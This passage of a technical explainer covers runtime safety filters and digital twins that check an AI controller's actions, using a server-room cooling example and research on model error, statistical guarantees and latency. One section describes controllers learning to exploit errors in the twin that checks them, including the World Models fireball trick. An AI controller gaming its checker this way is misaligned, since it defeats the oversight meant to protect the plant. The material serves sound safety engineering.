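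In the server room, PS2F would help only if engineers already knew a good operating point. The proof also assumes an exact model with no disturbances, but the heat from the servers keeps changing.

### Recovering from a small model error

Correcting an action as little as possible often leaves the plant with no safety margin. If the filter applies 52.5 kW and the servers give off 120 kW, the model predicts 26.175 °C a minute later. If the room is actually at 26.2 °C by then, even the fastest recovery peaks at 27.025 °C, which is over the limit, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Shortening the horizon doesn't help, because the old plan also breaks the limit.

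A common remedy is *soft constraints*, which let a plan exceed a limit by an amount called *slack*. The filter first minimises the total slack, then looks for the smallest correction within the relaxed limits. In the server room, it raises cooling to 72.5 kW, which gives the fastest possible recovery. Tearle and colleagues also softened the track limits and the terminal set so that their solver always had an answer.

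Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that soft constraints alone don't ensure that the plant ever returns to safety, since the total slack may stay the same from one step to the next. Their *predictive control barrier function* makes it shrink. It is the smallest possible value of

α × (slack at the terminal set) + (sum of the slacks at all earlier steps)

where α is a large weight. The planned limits become slightly tighter with every step into the future, so a predicted violation needs less slack as it comes one step nearer. Around the terminal set, engineers also supply a function that some action can always reduce until the plant is inside. Together, these changes make the total fall at every step until it reaches zero, as long as the plant starts within a certain region and nothing else disturbs it.

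They tested this in simulation on a car that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead, and the car returned to safety from all the extreme starting positions they tried. A system needs spare capacity to recover this way. If the servers gave off 120 kW of heat and the cooling removed 120 kW, the server room would stay at 27.025 °C until the servers gave off less heat.

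### Chattering

A filter can keep a plant safe but make its equipment jump back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, demonstrates this with an inverted pendulum and a filter that switches to a backup controller when the pendulum's angle and speed reach the edge of an ellipse. When the proposed torque pushed the pendulum towards its limits, the applied torque jumped rapidly between the proposed value and the backup's. The filter was also very cautious, because the ellipse covered only about 17 per cent of the combinations of angle and speed within the limits.

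In the server room, a smaller correction can keep cooling steadier. Suppose the servers give off a steady 60 kW and the AI controller keeps trying to reduce cooling to 40 kW. If the filter switches to the backup, cooling changes by 20 kW every minute and eventually cycles through 40, 60, 80 and 60 kW. The predictive filter instead applies 52.5, 54.4 and 55.8 kW in the first three minutes and gradually approaches 60 kW, while the room settles at 25.8 °C.

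Predictive filters can still chatter when the plant is close to a limit. Tearle and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes between successive actions, but weighted it far below the main term so that the filter would still leave safe commands almost unchanged.

Another remedy is a *multi-step filter*, which predicts several of the AI controller's future proposals and minimises the corrections to all of them. It can then make a small correction early instead of a large one later. Wabersich and colleagues define the ideal filter as the one with the smallest total correction over the whole run. Nobody can build it, because future proposals are usually unknown. A multi-step filter has to predict them, so its performance depends on how accurate those predictions are.

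### What engineers still have to compute in advance

The terminal set still requires an offline proof, which is sometimes simple. For the hanging pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose low speeds and angles within 30 degrees of the bottom, where applying no torque is safe. A moving racing car has no such resting state, so Tearle and colleagues used states close to steady driving along the centre line. They approximated the car's motion with linear equations for 21 curvatures and computed one feedback controller and one ellipsoid shape that worked for all 21.

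They then had to check the result against the original nonlinear model, so they used an optimisation program to search for a state from which the car would leave the set. It found none in 1,000 attempts from random starting points. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because such a search can miss the worst case. They also assumed constant curvature, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the points where a straight meets a bend.

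Terminal sets can be small because the plan extends them. In the simulated car with the 2-metre limit, the terminal set allowed the speed to differ from its target by only about 0.2 metres per second, although the limits allowed at least 4. With 50-step plans, the filter could still use positions right up to the sideways limits.

Two related kinds of filter do more of this work before operation. *Hamilton-Jacobi* filters compute the largest safe set in advance, much as the server room's shield did by repeatedly deleting losing states. During operation, they only look up the current state. But Wabersich and Zeilinger note that computing safe sets in advance is often practical only for plants described by up to three or four quantities, unless engineers accept cautious approximations.

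A *control barrier function* is a barrier certificate that doesn't depend on a particular controller. Engineers prove offline that some permitted action can always keep the plant on the safe side of it. At each step, the filter chooses the such action closest to the one the controller proposed, without planning a whole sequence. This takes much less computation during operation than a predictive filter and can give smooth corrections, but control barrier functions, like other barrier certificates, are hard to find for complicated plants. A predictive filter needs a proof only for the terminal set and plans a safe sequence of actions into that set during operation, so it can handle larger plants if the solver finishes within the control interval.

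## How accurate the twin has to be

The *fidelity* of a digital twin is how closely its predictions match what the plant does. No twin matches perfectly, so a safety filter needs a margin for the twin's errors, and engineers need to find out how large those errors can get. Live measurements help, but they reveal some errors too late to correct.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example in the server room | When a live twin can notice it |
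|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The room warms 25 per cent faster than modelled | When readings differ from forecasts |
| Missing physics or event | A failed compressor limits cooling to 80 kW | Only when the room needs more than 80 kW |
| Wrong estimate of the present state | The thermometer always reads 0.5 °C too low | Never, with a single thermometer |
| *Drift*, a change that makes a once accurate twin inaccurate | A worn valve raises cooling more and more slowly | When the controller next raises cooling quickly |

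An offline proof can allow for any of these errors if engineers think of them in advance. For example, it can cover every warming rate between 0.01 and 0.0125 °C per kilowatt. But a finished proof can't detect when the plant departs from the proof's model, so engineers would have to add a monitor that compares the two, such as one generated by a method called ModelPlex. A live twin allows this comparison at every step, because a reading follows each forecast.

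The comparison reveals only errors that affect the plant's present behaviour. Suppose the compressor has failed. While the servers give off 60 kW, the room never needs more than 80 kW of cooling, so the forecasts stay accurate. At 25.0 °C the check approves a drop to 40 kW of cooling, and then the servers get busier and give off 120 kW. The twin predicts readings of 25.8, 26.4, 26.8 and 27.0 °C as cooling rises again. The real readings are 25.8, 26.4, 26.8 and 27.2 °C, so the first mismatch appears when the room is already over its limit. The room then warms by 0.4 °C every minute.

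Faults in emergency equipment can stay hidden like this for months. Liu and David (2025) point out in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* that a twin's connection to the plant allows deliberate experiments as well as passive observation. Running the cooling at 120 kW for a few minutes every week would have exposed the failed compressor.

The thermometer error is even harder to find. The twin starts from the reading and predicts how much the temperature will change. If every reading is 0.5 °C too low, the predicted changes are still right, so the forecasts match the readings even as the room reaches 27.5 °C. Only a second thermometer would reveal the problem. Research on safety filters often leaves this problem out. The tutorial by Wabersich and colleagues, for example, assumes direct measurements of the plant's state.

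### Qantas flight 72

False sensor data can also make a protective system cause an accident. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes such an accident on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data and inertial reference units began sending intermittent false values, some of them for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, an aircraft stalls, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

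Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in this angle by pitching the aircraft down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. Only one of the three units was faulty, so the software must reject false values even when the aircraft has spare sensors.

A false reading is less dangerous in a server room than in an aircraft. If the reading is too high, the filter raises the cooling and wastes some electricity. Full cooling is safe at any temperature, so the filter can also use it whenever two thermometers disagree. But lowering an aircraft's nose sharply is appropriate only if the aircraft is close to stalling. The filter depends much more on a correct estimate of the current state when no action is safe in every state.

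### How errors accumulate

Suppose the twin's prediction for one step is wrong by at most w if it starts from the exact state. Suppose also that each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. The error is then at most w after one step, L × w + w after two, and so on. After N steps it is at most

w × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N − 1)) = w × (L^N − 1) / (L − 1)

With w = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.06 after 5 steps and 0.57 after 20. The horizon is four times as long, but the bound is more than nine times as large. If L is exactly 1, as in the server room, errors add up to at most N × w. If L is less than 1, the total error never exceeds w / (1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9. An error in the initial state also grows when L = 1.1, and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps.

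A look-ahead check needs a bound on this accumulated error. The check starts from a new measurement at every control interval, so N only has to cover the planned recovery. An offline proof for a fixed period has to bound the error over the whole period. The controller's corrections can keep the error small, but the proof has to show that they do.

A proof based on an invariant set needs a bound for only one step, but the bound has to apply everywhere in the set, including states that the plant has never visited. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use a control barrier function h, which is negative only in unsafe states. Their filter permits an action only if

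h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

where c is the margin for model error and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the real value of h is never more than c below the prediction, it is still at least (1 − γ) × h(present state) after each step. It therefore never becomes negative, and the plant stays safe forever. If c is too small, the plant may become unsafe. If it is too large, the filter may find no permitted action at all.

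A very small model error can invalidate a permanent guarantee. Suppose sunlight adds 1 kW of heat that the server room's model leaves out. A five-minute forecast is wrong by just 0.05 °C. But if the servers give off 120 kW and cooling is already at its maximum of 120 kW, the room keeps warming by 0.6 °C an hour. The states with 120 kW of cooling no longer form an invariant set, and lowering the temperature limit only delays the violation. The room needs at least 1 kW of spare cooling. A runtime check with a lasting guarantee therefore needs two bounds, one on the error that builds up during a recovery and one on the one-step error in the set where the recovery ends.

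### A room that warms 25 per cent faster

Suppose the room actually warms by 0.0125 °C a minute for each excess kilowatt, but the twin still uses 0.01. The room is at 25.0 °C, the AI controller proposes 40 kW of cooling, and the check approves because the twin predicts a peak of exactly 27 °C. The servers then give off 120 kW, and the backup raises cooling as fast as it can.

| Minute | Cooling | Predicted reading | Actual reading |
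|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 kW | 25.8 °C | 26.00 °C |
| 2 | 60 kW | 26.4 °C | 26.75 °C |
| 3 | 80 kW | 26.8 °C | 27.25 °C |
| 4 | 100 kW | 27.0 °C | 27.50 °C |
| 5 | 120 kW | 27.0 °C | 27.50 °C |

The first reading reveals the error because it is 0.2 °C above the top of the twin's predicted range. By then the room is at 26.0 °C with 40 kW of cooling, and even the fastest recovery peaks at 27.5 °C, so a margin is still needed even with monitoring. If the warming rate could be as high as 0.0125, a drop to 40 kW can cause 2.5 °C of warming, so the check must stop approving that drop above 24.5 °C.

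The error could also take longer to show. If the servers give off 104 kW or less in the first minute, the reading is at most 25.8 °C, which is within the twin's worst-case forecast. The twin would not detect the error unless it also measured the servers' heat.

A rougher bound on the twin's error requires a larger safety margin, which rules out more actions. The twin's error is at most 0.2 °C in the first minute, then 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 °C as cooling catches up with the heat, for a total of at most 0.5 °C. If the engineers know only that the error never exceeds 0.2 °C a minute, they have to allow for 0.8 °C over the four minutes and can't approve the drop above 24.2 °C. The tightened limits of a predictive safety filter have to cover the same errors.

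### Testing a model against recorded runs

Engineers cannot find a model's errors from its equations alone, so they estimate the errors from recordings of the plant. In *conformance testing*, the model predicts a set of possible outcomes for each time step, and engineers check whether the recorded outcomes fall inside that set. A model is *reachset conformant* if its sets contain everything the real plant could do, for every permitted starting state and sequence of actions. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety result from the model to the plant.

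Recordings can never fully establish it. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, state that nobody can certify the exact condition from finite data, and offer a probability instead. Their method takes an ordinary model and adds unknown disturbances to its equations. An optimisation program then finds the smallest disturbances for which the predicted sets contain all the recorded runs. The probability that the sets also contain a new run is, on average, at least

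1 − d / (n + 1)

where n is the number of recorded runs and d is the number of disturbance sizes that the program had to fit. In their pendulum example, d is 5, so 500 runs give an average of 99 per cent. They can also be almost certain (with a chance of error below one in a million) that the probability is at least 95 per cent. Raising this to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs.

The guarantee applies to runs of the same length as the recorded ones, and the pendulum runs in the experiments last only ten steps of 0.05 seconds each. It also requires the recorded runs and the new one to be independent samples from the same conditions. If engineers choose test runs that push the plant hard, the probability applies to runs of that kind, not to normal operation.

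In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the idea to a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight runs with the brake hot, cold, wet or corroded. One ordinary model fitted to six of the runs together had a mean squared error for brake pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to a single run. A conformant model based on the same six runs predicted sets wide enough to contain the other two as well. They say eight runs are enough to demonstrate the method but not to give a useful guarantee. By the formula above, six runs guarantee at most 86 per cent, even with only one fitted size.

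The brake study also proves that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. Engineers at a data centre could therefore test the pumps, chillers and rooms separately, but the combined model is usually more cautious than one fitted to the whole plant.

Recorded runs contain little data on states that the plant rarely visits, but a proof about an invariant set must cover every state in it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the model's error in every state, including those without data. However, they measure the error against a detailed simulator, so the bound does not cover the simulator's own errors. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a similar bound for stochastic systems, which holds over the whole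 state space with a stated probability.

### Error ranges from past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a list of past errors into a range for the next one. It doesn't matter how the twin works or what shape the distribution of errors has. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect K prediction errors from data that nobody used to build the twin.
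2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a failure probability δ, and take the error at position (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

The next error is at most this large with probability at least 1 − δ. For a probability of 99 per cent, K must be at least 99, because with fewer errors the required position is past the end of the list.

For the server room, engineers could record the twin's largest one-minute error on each of 99 days. If the largest of these values is 0.2 °C, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that the twin's errors will stay within 0.2 °C throughout the next day. Counting whole days matters because errors in successive minutes are not independent, and errors that exceeded a limit in 1 per cent of minutes would exceed it about 14 times a day.

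The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 days that the engineers might have recorded. If they recorded unusually calm days, the range will be too small. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true probability across these possible sets. With 99 days, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true probability is below 99 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is below 97 per cent. Taking the largest error from 459 days instead would reduce the chance of falling below 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

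The method assumes that the new day is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. A new AI controller can break this assumption. Suppose the old controller never set cooling below 60 kW. In the room that warms 25 per cent faster, the twin's error was then at most 0.15 °C a minute. A new controller that goes down to 20 kW can raise the error to 0.25 °C a minute. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee over to a new controller, but only by bounding how far the change can shift the data. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) says its guarantees may fail if the robot's own actions shift the data, and suggests switching to a more conservative filter when predictions become unreliable.

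Other methods adjust the range during operation. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) becomes more cautious after an error outside the range and less cautious after errors within it. In the long run, the share of errors outside the range approaches a chosen level. The paper calls this a soft guarantee because it limits only the average. The errors outside the range could therefore all occur within the same dangerous hour.

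Trakas and colleagues start with a large margin that engineers know is safe, and reduce it only when there is enough evidence. Each smaller margin has a score that starts at 1. In their example, the score is multiplied by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin, and by 0.55 otherwise. The margin qualifies once its score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps, or about an hour in the server room. If a margin has at least a 10 per cent risk of being exceeded at every step, the chance that it ever qualifies is at most 5 per cent. The filter also needs a bound on how much the risk may increase after a margin qualifies, since a margin that was large enough may not stay so.

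### Events that are not in the data

Suppose a cooling pump fails on average once in ten years, and the engineers have recordings of 500 days without a failure. Neither conformance testing nor conformal prediction will make the twin accurate for the day the pump fails. Failures happen on only about 0.03 per cent of days, so a guarantee that covers 99 per cent of days remains true even if the twin is completely wrong every day the pump fails.

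If the failure has a new cause, such as a design fault in a pump installed last week, future days no longer resemble the recorded ones, and the guarantee does not apply. Recording more ordinary days does not help in either case. Engineers have to add the pump failure to the model themselves, or switch off a pump in a controlled test and record what happens.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that if a model has no way to represent a hazard, adjusting its probabilities will not make up for the omission. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty is also limited by what the model can represent. Schoellig and colleagues note that one common method, Bayesian linear regression, is overconfident if engineers chose the wrong form for the equations.

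### Training and checking in the same twin

A digital twin is also convenient for training an AI controller. If the same twin later checks the controller's actions, it cannot catch mistakes the controller learned from the twin's errors.

Training a controller in the twin can lead it to take wrongly approved actions more often than it would by chance. In the room that warms 25 per cent faster, any drop to 40 kW between 24.5 and 25.0 °C is unsafe, but the twin predicts that it is safe. If training rewards the controller for saving electricity and penalises it for overheating the simulated room, it will tend to learn to make these drops, because in the twin they save electricity without overheating the room. It would then make them routinely, and the check would approve every one, whereas a controller trained elsewhere might rarely make them.

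Learning programs do exploit errors in their models. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a computer game. The program found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the imitation but not in the real game. When the researchers made the imitation more random, this trick became harder to use, and the program did better in the real game. Frauenknecht and colleagues found fewer safety violations with their certainty condition, which also suggests that programs exploit model errors. Neither experiment used a twin of a working plant, so they don't show how common the problem would be with a well-maintained twin.

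One remedy is to train the controller in many versions of the simulator. Liu and David call this *domain randomisation* and describe it as the most common way to prepare a controller for the real world. For the server room, engineers could vary the warming rate between 0.008 and 0.014 and the speed of the cooling between 10 and 20 kW a minute. The controller then cannot rely on one particular error in the simulator. But engineers can only vary what they have thought of, so a failed compressor would still be missing from every version.

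Another remedy is to check actions with an independent model. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a learned model to rank a robot's possible actions by progress and risk. A separate model of the robot's shape, joints and braking distance then rejects any action that breaks a limit, however highly the learned model ranked it. In 600 simulated runs, adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the separate model alone. But the learned model still failed to predict 14 per cent of collisions, which is a good reason not to rely on it for the final check.

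The independent model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its errors make it too cautious. For the server room, it could be the one-line equation with a warming rate of 0.0125. That model would block some safe actions, but also the drops the controller had learned to exploit. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover loads missing from the robot's model or blind spots in its sensors. Two models can also share errors if engineers build them from the same drawings or connect them to the same thermometer.

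### Updating the twin during operation

The main advantage of a twin over an offline proof is that it can be updated live. If the twin measures both temperature and heat, a few readings are enough to show that the warming rate is 0.0125. From then on, the check blocks drops to 40 kW when the room is above 24.5 °C. A proof that assumed 0.01 would no longer apply, and people might not notice. A proof covering the whole range from 0.01 to 0.0125 would still be valid, but the room would have to run cautiously even if its true rate were 0.01.

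However, the guarantee that one safe action always leads to another assumes that the model stays the same, and every update changes the model. In the table for the fast-warming room, the check approves 40 kW at 25.0 °C. The twin corrects its warming rate a minute later, too late to change that action, and the check then finds that no action is safe any more.

Updates to the twin can also be wrong. Suppose the twin has no measurement of the servers' heat and assumes 120 kW. On a quiet weekend the servers give off only 60 kW, so with 40 kW of cooling the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute instead of the predicted 0.8. If the software corrects for the difference by changing the twin's warming rate, it lowers that rate from 0.01 to 0.0025. The check would then approve cutting the cooling to 40 kW at 26.5 °C. If the servers became busy on Monday morning, the room would reach 28.5 °C, because its actual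 rate is still 0.01.

After an update, statistical guarantees need new error data, because the recorded errors came from the old twin. If the plant has not changed, engineers can run the new twin on old recordings and collect its errors. They must exclude the recordings used for the update, or the errors will look too small. If the plant has changed, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say no statistical guarantee is possible until there are enough new measurements. Until then, they recommend enlarging the model's disturbances by a margin based on experience and repeating the safety analysis.

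For later updates, engineers use a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old uncertainty the new model must keep. At 1, the new model covers all the old runs, which suits a plant that has not changed. At 0, they start again with only new data. Lower values let the model adapt faster, but it may no longer cover rare conditions that still matter, such as the hottest week of last summer.

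The software can widen the margins as soon as readings and forecasts disagree, since the worst result is usually wasted electricity. But narrowing them can let unsafe actions through, so it should wait for statistical evidence of the kind Trakas and colleagues require and a new check of the set where recoveries end.

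## How fast the check has to be

The server-room calculations so far assume that each action takes effect at the moment of the thermometer reading it is based on. In a real plant, there is always a delay between the two, called *latency*. The plant keeps changing during that delay, so a check that ignores latency can approve an unsafe action even if the twin is perfectly accurate.

### Where the time goes

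Latency has five parts. The table gives invented times for the server room, which add up to one minute.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The thermometer adjusts to the air, and the network collects its reading | 20 s |
| Updating the twin | Software estimates the room's present state | 5 s |
| Computing the check | The twin predicts what the proposed action would lead to | 10 s |
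| Sending the command | The approved action travels to the cooling plant | 1 s |
| Moving the actuator | The valve turns to its new position | 24 s |

A computer ten times as fast would cut the third part to 1 second, but the total only to 51 seconds. A quicker thermometer or valve would help this room more.

Computing takes up a larger share of the time in fast machines. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a runtime check on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car that chooses an action every 50 milliseconds. Its laser scanner delivers 40 readings a second and its camera 20, so a measurement can be 25 or 50 milliseconds old before the computer starts processing it. The check then has 10 or 25 milliseconds to run.

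Engineers have to allow for the longest time each part can take, because one late decision can cause an accident. That time can be far longer than the average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplex system for a robot that follows a path. Its decision module needed 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst case, nearly 150 times as long. The worst case still took less than a tenth of the control interval, but allowing ten times the average would have been far too little.

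The longest time measured in a test may not be the longest possible. The model car's software ran on ordinary Linux, which can interrupt a program when other work comes up, so Musau and colleagues report only the longest times they observed. A *real-time operating system*, which lets engineers set priorities and time limits for each task, makes an upper limit easier to establish. For filters that solve an optimisation problem, the solving time can also vary with the state, and Jäger and colleagues note that a maximum solving time is hard to guarantee for many nonlinear plants.

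### Predicting where the action will take effect

If engineers know the delay, the check can compensate for it:

1. Take the latest measurement and note its age.
2. Look up the commands that have acted on the plant since then, and those still on their way.
3. Use the model to predict the plant's state at the moment the new action will take effect.
4. Apply the usual safety test to that predicted state.

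*Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) uses such a prediction for late measurements in epidemic models. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) does the same for late actions, using a stored history of commands.

Suppose the server room is getting 60 kW of cooling and the AI controller proposes cutting this to 40 kW. In the minute before the new command takes effect, the room can warm by 0.01 × (120 − 60) = 0.6 °C. The drop to 40 kW can then add 2.0 °C, as before. The check can therefore approve the drop only if the reading is at most 27 − 2.0 − 0.6 = 24.4 °C. A check that ignored the delay would approve it at 25.0 °C, and the room could reach 27.6 °C.

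The delay requires a larger safety margin when the twin's model may be wrong. If the room may warm 25 per cent faster than the twin predicts, the minute of waiting can add 0.75 °C and the drop can add 2.5 °C, so the threshold falls to 23.75 °C.

Faster data can recover part of this loss if the delay is in the sensing. Suppose the whole one-minute delay is in the thermometer reading, but a power meter immediately shows that the servers gave off 70 kW during that minute. The room has warmed by only 0.1 °C since the reading, so the threshold is 24.9 °C. A slow valve is worse, because nobody knows in advance how much heat the servers will give off while it turns, so the check has to assume 120 kW.

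Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, point out that a filter cannot take back commands it has already sent. Those commands have to keep the plant safe until the next one takes effect, including when the filter is first switched on. They simulated a car that responds 1.2 seconds after each command and is catching up with a slower vehicle. With a filter that tested the present state, the car broke the distance and acceleration limits. With a filter that used prediction, the car kept to both limits, and its speed and distance matched those without delay.

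The prediction depends on knowing the delay. When the filter was set for a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2, the car broke the distance limit again unless a margin for prediction errors was added. In the server room, a check that allows for one minute when the real delay is two could approve the drop at 24.4 °C and let the room reach 27.6 °C. If the delay varies, engineers can make it constant by holding every command until a fixed time after the reading, long enough to cover the worst case. Each action then takes effect at a known time, but engineers lose the benefit of the quick cycles.

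### How much the computer has to simulate

A check that looks ahead has to simulate the plant much faster than the plant itself moves. The required speed is

horizon × number of simulations / computing time available

Suppose a check has one second to run 100 simulations, each covering the next 10 minutes with different disturbances. It has to simulate 100 × 600 = 60,000 seconds of plant time, so it must run 60,000 times faster than real time. If it can use 30 seconds of the server room's one-minute control interval, it still has to run 2,000 times faster than real time.

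The one-line equation for the room is easily fast enough, because ten one-minute steps in each of 100 simulations make only 1,000 short calculations. A detailed simulation of the airflow around every rack may be too slow to model even one room in real time. Even the F-16 model in the Black-Box Simplex tests, which simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, would need roughly 1,100 such laptops to reach 60,000 times real time.

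### Cheaper checks and what they cost

The usual remedy for a slow simulation is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that engineers fit to the simulation's results. Datta, Sharif and Banad (*Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging*, 2026) review twins for stacked computer chips, where detailed simulations of heat and stress are too slow for real-time control. They find that more than 80 per cent of the published "digital twins" in this field only monitor the chips or run offline, and they name latency as one of three main obstacles to closed-loop control. They recommend surrogates that combine physics with machine learning.

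A surrogate adds its own error to that of the model it approximates. If the detailed simulation is within 0.2 °C of the real room and the surrogate is within 0.1 °C of the simulation, the check needs a margin of 0.3 °C. A learned surrogate can also be very inaccurate for states its training data did not cover.

Another option is to do most of the computation in advance. Jäger and colleagues use several backup controllers and compute offline the sets of states that each one can recover from under different conditions. During operation, the decision module only combines the sets that fit the current conditions, which is why it usually needs so little time. The stored sets can be as detailed as the offline computer allows, but like an offline proof, they go out of date when the plant changes.

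A shorter horizon makes the check proportionally faster, but the check may miss a later accident, as the two-minute check of the server room did. Musau and colleagues looked one second ahead, about as long as their car needs to stop from 1.5 metres per second. In simulated races at that speed, with obstacles on the track, a car steered by a neural network using a camera collided in four out of five runs in one setting, despite the check and a backup controller. The short horizon was not the only possible cause, because the backup had no safety proof. But a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions in later runs, although the backup then drove much more of the time.

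With enough hardware, simulations can run in parallel without losing accuracy. But no single simulation runs faster, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Even with 100 processors, each processor would have to simulate 10 minutes in one second, or 600 times faster than real time.

Engineers can also pair a fast model with a slow, accurate one. In the server room, the one-line equation could check every action, while an airflow simulation runs once an hour. If their predictions differ, the software widens the equation's margin. Until the simulation finishes, the equation keeps its old margin, which has to cover anything that could change within the hour.

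### Reachable sets computed during operation

Engineers long computed reachable sets almost only offline, but the model-car experiments show how a small computer can compute them within a control interval. The program divides the one-second horizon into ten steps and encloses the car's possible states at each step in a box. It then repeats the calculation with steps half as long, provided it estimates that it can finish in time. Each repetition takes about twice as long as the previous pass and gives tighter boxes. Every completed pass encloses all the states the modelled car could reach, so stopping early can cause false refusals but not false approvals.

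The table shows the times on the car's own computer, a Jetson TX2. A check counts as late if it takes longer than the time allowed. Each row covers 30 one-minute runs.

| Speed | Time allowed | Average time | Longest time, averaged over the runs | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0.00% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
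| 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks a second, 1.61 per cent means about 19 late checks a minute. Most probably still finished within the 50-millisecond control interval. In the last row, however, the longest time varied so much between runs that a few checks probably overran the interval.

The car's model has only four quantities. Four years later, Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, used a desktop graphics card to compute reachable sets for six linked drones with 72 quantities. Computing the sets for two seconds of flight took about 0.2 seconds. Running 100,000 sample simulations took 2.2 seconds, and such simulations can miss the worst case. The method also ran about ten times a second in a planner for a real robot arm. It is fast because it restricts the formulas that describe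 each set, but this makes the sets somewhat too large. For a single drone with a neural-network controller, the sets grew much too large over longer horizons, and in 42 per cent of cases they grew without limit.

In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute the complete set of unrecoverable states during operation, a task that used to take minutes to hours. For a standard pursuit problem described by three quantities, their program does this 66 times a second on a small computer built for robots and 112 times a second on a workstation. A filter can therefore use a new set as soon as its model changes.

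The number of quantities remains the main obstacle. With four quantities and 31 values for each, the grid has almost a million cells, which the program processed in 16 milliseconds on the workstation. At the same speed per cell, a fifth quantity would increase the time to half a second, and a sixth would increase it to about 15 seconds. The method might suit a server room described by a few temperatures, but not one described by hundreds.

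### An accelerator that outpaces its twin

Brynes, King and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built a twin for particle accelerators and deployed it on CLARA, an electron accelerator in England. When someone changes a magnet or other setting, the twin simulates the beam's path through the machine. It uses only 4,096 particles to represent the beam, to save time. An update still takes a few seconds on a small accelerator, even if the result for the first stretch is already stored. This is typically longer than the time between beam pulses, so the twin cannot check every pulse.

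The twin avoids some of this work without losing accuracy. If all the settings match an earlier run, it returns the stored result. Otherwise, it starts the simulation at the first section that has changed. To speed it up further, Brynes and colleagues suggest using a larger computer, fewer particles or machine-learning models. They tried a simple neural network on part of another accelerator. Its results differed noticeably from the detailed simulation's, but they had trained it only to demonstrate the software. They also want any twin to be carefully compared with beam measurements before it is allowed to adjust the machine.

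A check that delays new settings by a few seconds may still be practical if the accelerator can safely keep running on the old ones in the meantime. A fault that could cause damage within a single pulse would need a separate, much faster protection system.

### When the answer comes late

If the check doesn't finish in time, the filter must never treat the proposed action as approved. It has to carry out an action already known to be safe, such as the next command in a stored backup sequence. The timer that enforces the deadline should run separately from the check so that it still works if the check crashes.

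Approvals also need an expiry time, because an approval that arrives a minute late is as dangerous as a one-minute delay left out of the check.

Some plants can continue their current action until the check finishes. At 25.0 °C with 60 kW of cooling, the server room can wait two minutes, because a recovery started at that point peaks at 26.8 °C. Waiting a third minute would raise the peak to 27.4 °C. With 120 kW of cooling, the room can wait as long as necessary. A robot arm that has stopped can usually wait too, but a car at speed or an aircraft near the ground cannot.

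### Timing assumptions in offline proofs

An offline proof has no such deadline and may take days to compute. During operation, only the controller has to run on time. Bounding the outputs of even a small neural network can take minutes. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 378 seconds for its own method on a network with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons. A runtime check can skip this step, because the controller has already proposed a specific action.

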